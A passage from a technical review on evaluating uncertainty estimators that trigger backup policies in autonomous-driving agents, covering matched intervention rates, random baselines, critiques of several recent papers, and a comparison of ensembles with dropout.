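Suppose a frozen policy crashes in 40 of 1,000 drives. The tester reruns the same drives with estimator X, which triggers the backup in 100 of them, including 24 of the 40 that had crashed. Triggering the backup in 100 randomly chosen drives would cover 4 of those 40 on average, and rarely more than 8.

Estimator Y triggers the backup in 300 drives and covers 30 crashes.

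| Trigger | Drives with intervention | Crashes covered | Crashes not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Random | 100 | 4 on average | 36 |
| X | 100 | 24 | 16 |
| Random | 300 | 12 on average | 28 |
| Y | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Y with a higher threshold | 100 | 18 | 22 |

X covers six times as many crashes as random intervention at X's rate, whereas Y covers only 2.5 times as many as random intervention at Y's rate. The usual argument would still favour Y, because if the backup prevented every crash it covered, the agent with Y would crash 10 times and the agent with X 16 times.

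The ratio to the random result tends to fall as the intervention rate rises, so it can't fairly compare estimators that intervene at different rates. An estimator that intervenes in every drive covers all 40 crashes, as does random intervention, which makes the ratio 1. The tester therefore raises Y's threshold until Y also intervenes in 100 drives. Y then covers 18 crashes, so X is better at this rate. Y might still be better at 300 drives, which is why the protocol uses several rates.

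An alarm can also come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the backup prevents three quarters of the crashes it covers and delays each safe drive by 10 seconds. X then prevents 18 crashes and delays 76 safe drives, or about 42 seconds of delay per crash prevented. Random intervention in 100 drives prevents 3 crashes and delays 96 safe drives, or 320 seconds per crash prevented.

### When the estimator is part of the policy

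Testing estimators with one frozen policy leaves out any benefit they provide during training. The EQN agent, for example, uses its ensemble to explore during training, so a better uncertainty estimate may lead to more useful experience and eventually to better driving. Someone choosing a system for a real truck could reasonably argue that only the complete agent's results matter, because that is what the truck will run.

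This is a good reason to compare whole agents on the safety-efficiency frontier, with equal tuning and computing. The result then supports a claim about the agents and no longer about their estimators. Testing each agent at several thresholds, and once without any, shows how much of its performance depends on the uncertainty check. The truck results in dense traffic allow such a comparison:

| Aleatoric threshold | IQN agent | EQN agent |
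|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7%, 33.0 s | 0.9%, 32.0 s |
| 3.0 | 0.5%, 34.7 s | 0.6%, 33.8 s |
| 2.0 | 0.2%, 39.2 s | 0.5%, 38.4 s |
| 1.0 | 0.0%, 61.2 s | 0.0%, 71.1 s |

Without a threshold, the EQN agent is safer and faster, so it is the better choice for an operator with no backup policy. With a threshold of 2.0, the IQN agent crashes less but takes slightly longer. If the EQN agent also uses an epistemic threshold, it reaches a 0.0% collision rate in 48.9 seconds, much faster than the fastest IQN setting with that rate. The better agent therefore depends on how much delay the operator accepts and which checks are available.

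Giving agents the same threshold also doesn't make them equally cautious. At a threshold of 1.0, both agents had a collision rate of 0.0%, but the EQN agent took about 10 seconds longer to cross. Hoel and colleagues don't report how often the backup took over, so crossing time is the closest available measure of caution.

At a threshold of 2.0, the crossing times differ by less than a second, and the agents crashed in about 2 and 5 of every 1,000 episodes. These results don't show that the single network has the better estimator. The difference is only about three crashes per 1,000 episodes, and the EQN agent had fewer crashes left for a threshold to prevent, which may have been the hardest to foresee.

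### Three recent papers against the protocol

| Part of the protocol | Xiong and colleagues | Abouelazm and colleagues | Marvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of uncertainty or risk tested | A monitor triggers braking | A guard stops the car when uncertainty is high | Uncertainty makes the training traffic harder |
| Same driving policy | Yes, a frozen planner | The guard acts on trained policies, but each epistemic estimator has its own policy | No, each method trains its own policy |
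| Same backup | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Thresholds from separate data | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Equal intervention rates | Equal false-alarm rates in open loop, separate thresholds in closed loop | Rates not reported | Does not apply |
| Computing | Smaller monitors compared with five retrained planners | Equal training steps | Equal training steps |
| Control triggers | A hand-written collision rule | None reported | Does not apply |

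#### Braking on a risk estimate

Xiong and colleagues come closest to following the protocol. All their monitors observe the same frozen planner and trigger the same brake. The team also reran the planner without a monitor, using the same random seeds, and it crashed in 63.9% of runs. The developers of the NeuroNCAP simulator had reported 68.7%. Using that published figure as the baseline would have made every monitor's improvement look almost five percentage points larger.

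The closed-loop comparison doesn't match intervention rates across monitors. For each monitor, the team chose the threshold with the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so one monitor may have braked more readily than another.

Every run contains a staged danger, so a car that stopped at a random early moment would probably avoid many of the collisions with stationary vehicles and with vehicles coming from the side. The hand-written collision rule is therefore a more useful reference than the planner alone.

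The average collision rate with the best monitor, RiskMonitor-G, was 9.6 points lower than with the rule. About 90% of this difference came from runs with oncoming vehicles. In the other two kinds of run, the collision rates differed by 2 points or less.

The open-loop test compares the monitors at equal false-alarm rates, using three rates for each of four planners. RiskMonitor-G detected the largest share of dangerous episodes in 11 of these 12 comparisons, including one tie with the rule. Its lead over the rule was statistically significant in only four. RiskMonitor-G is probably better than the rule, but by less than its AUROC alone might suggest.

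#### Stopping when uncertainty is high

Abouelazm and colleagues tested their stopping guard in both full and lighter traffic. In full traffic, the best version of their agent succeeded in 60.7% of drives without the guard and 67.2% with it. The version that used the Wasserstein distance succeeded in at most 60.6% without the guard and in 67.8% with it. Timeouts count as failures, so the guard can't have raised these rates simply by keeping the car stationary.

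The paper doesn't report how often the guard stopped the car, and it includes no comparison with random stops or a time-to-collision trigger. About 10% of the uncertainty values in the validation set were above the guard's threshold, but that share may have been quite different at the test junctions. Without the stopping rate and these comparisons, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from recognising danger and how much from driving through junctions more slowly.

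The guard used aleatoric uncertainty in both versions, so the choice of epistemic estimate affected only when the agent asked for expert advice during training. Percentile thresholds are a simple way to keep the request rates similar.

Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that the CVaR-based estimate consistently led to higher success, but their results include an exception. When ten steps of advice alternated with ten steps without, the CVaR-based version succeeded in 59.3% of full-traffic drives and the Wasserstein version in 60.6%. This difference is well within the variation between runs, as are several of the differences that favor CVaR.

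#### Using uncertainty only in training

Marvi and colleagues don't use uncertainty to trigger anything after training, so most of the protocol doesn't apply to their study. But they isolate one important confound by testing dropout without the extra reward.

Tuning is a more serious concern. The paper reports eight variants of the method besides the main version. They change the number of neighbours in the reward, the share of vehicles that receive it, the warm-up period or the way each vehicle learns its role. Six of the eight scored below ordinary training. If the team picked the main version for its results on these test maps, part of its 0.12-point lead over ordinary training comes from that choice.

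The results on other datasets are more convincing, because a choice made on the Waymo maps would not necessarily improve results on nuPlan and Argoverse 2. These results support the training method, but not the use of dropout over another estimator. Marvi and colleagues chose dropout because it needs only one network, and they name ensembles and evidential networks as alternatives to explore.

### Ensembles or dropout?

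The clearest evidence for ensembles comes from the grid and moon-landing experiments of Sedlmeier and colleagues. Those experiments did not involve traffic or measure whether recognising unfamiliar states prevented failures.

The results for driving are mixed. In Xiong and colleagues' open-loop test, the ensemble's large lead over dropout came from scoring the ensemble by votes based on the hand-written collision rule, the best of its four scoring methods. When both methods were scored by the spread of their plans' end points, dropout did slightly better.

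Even the comparison of end points isn't equal. Dropout was active only in one small part of the planner, so it could not reflect uncertainty about what the cameras showed. The ensemble had five members, each with all the modules from the planner's second training stage retrained. In NeuroNCAP, dropout had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

Marvi and colleagues provide the best evidence that dropout can be useful in driving. Their dropout-based estimate clearly separated the vehicles most likely to fail from the rest. They did not test an ensemble, which might have done better.

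Two studies weaken the case for a general preference for ensembles, though neither tested driving. Masksembles struck the best balance in the study by Bykovets and colleagues, and the evidential network of Shithil and Liu was better calibrated than ensembles and dropout.

A comparison of crash rates could favour ensembles over dropout even if their uncertainty estimates were equally good. The truck's ensemble of quantile networks drove better than the single network even when its uncertainty estimates weren't used, whereas dropout made the policy of Marvi and colleagues worse. A team that trained one agent with each method and counted crashes might therefore see a large advantage for the ensemble that was unrelated to its uncertainty estimates.

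The evidence modestly favors ensembles for detecting unfamiliar states, if the extra computing is practical. It doesn't show that ensembles prevent more crashes than dropout at the same intervention rate.

The estimator of Kahn and colleagues combines an ensemble of networks with dropout. Their published results don't separate the effects of the two methods, but the same design could be used to do so. A tester could freeze the driving policy, measure the disagreement between the networks with dropout switched off, and separately measure the spread across dropout passes within a single network. Each measure would then trigger the same backup in 10% of the same drives, and the tester could count the crashes each one prevented.
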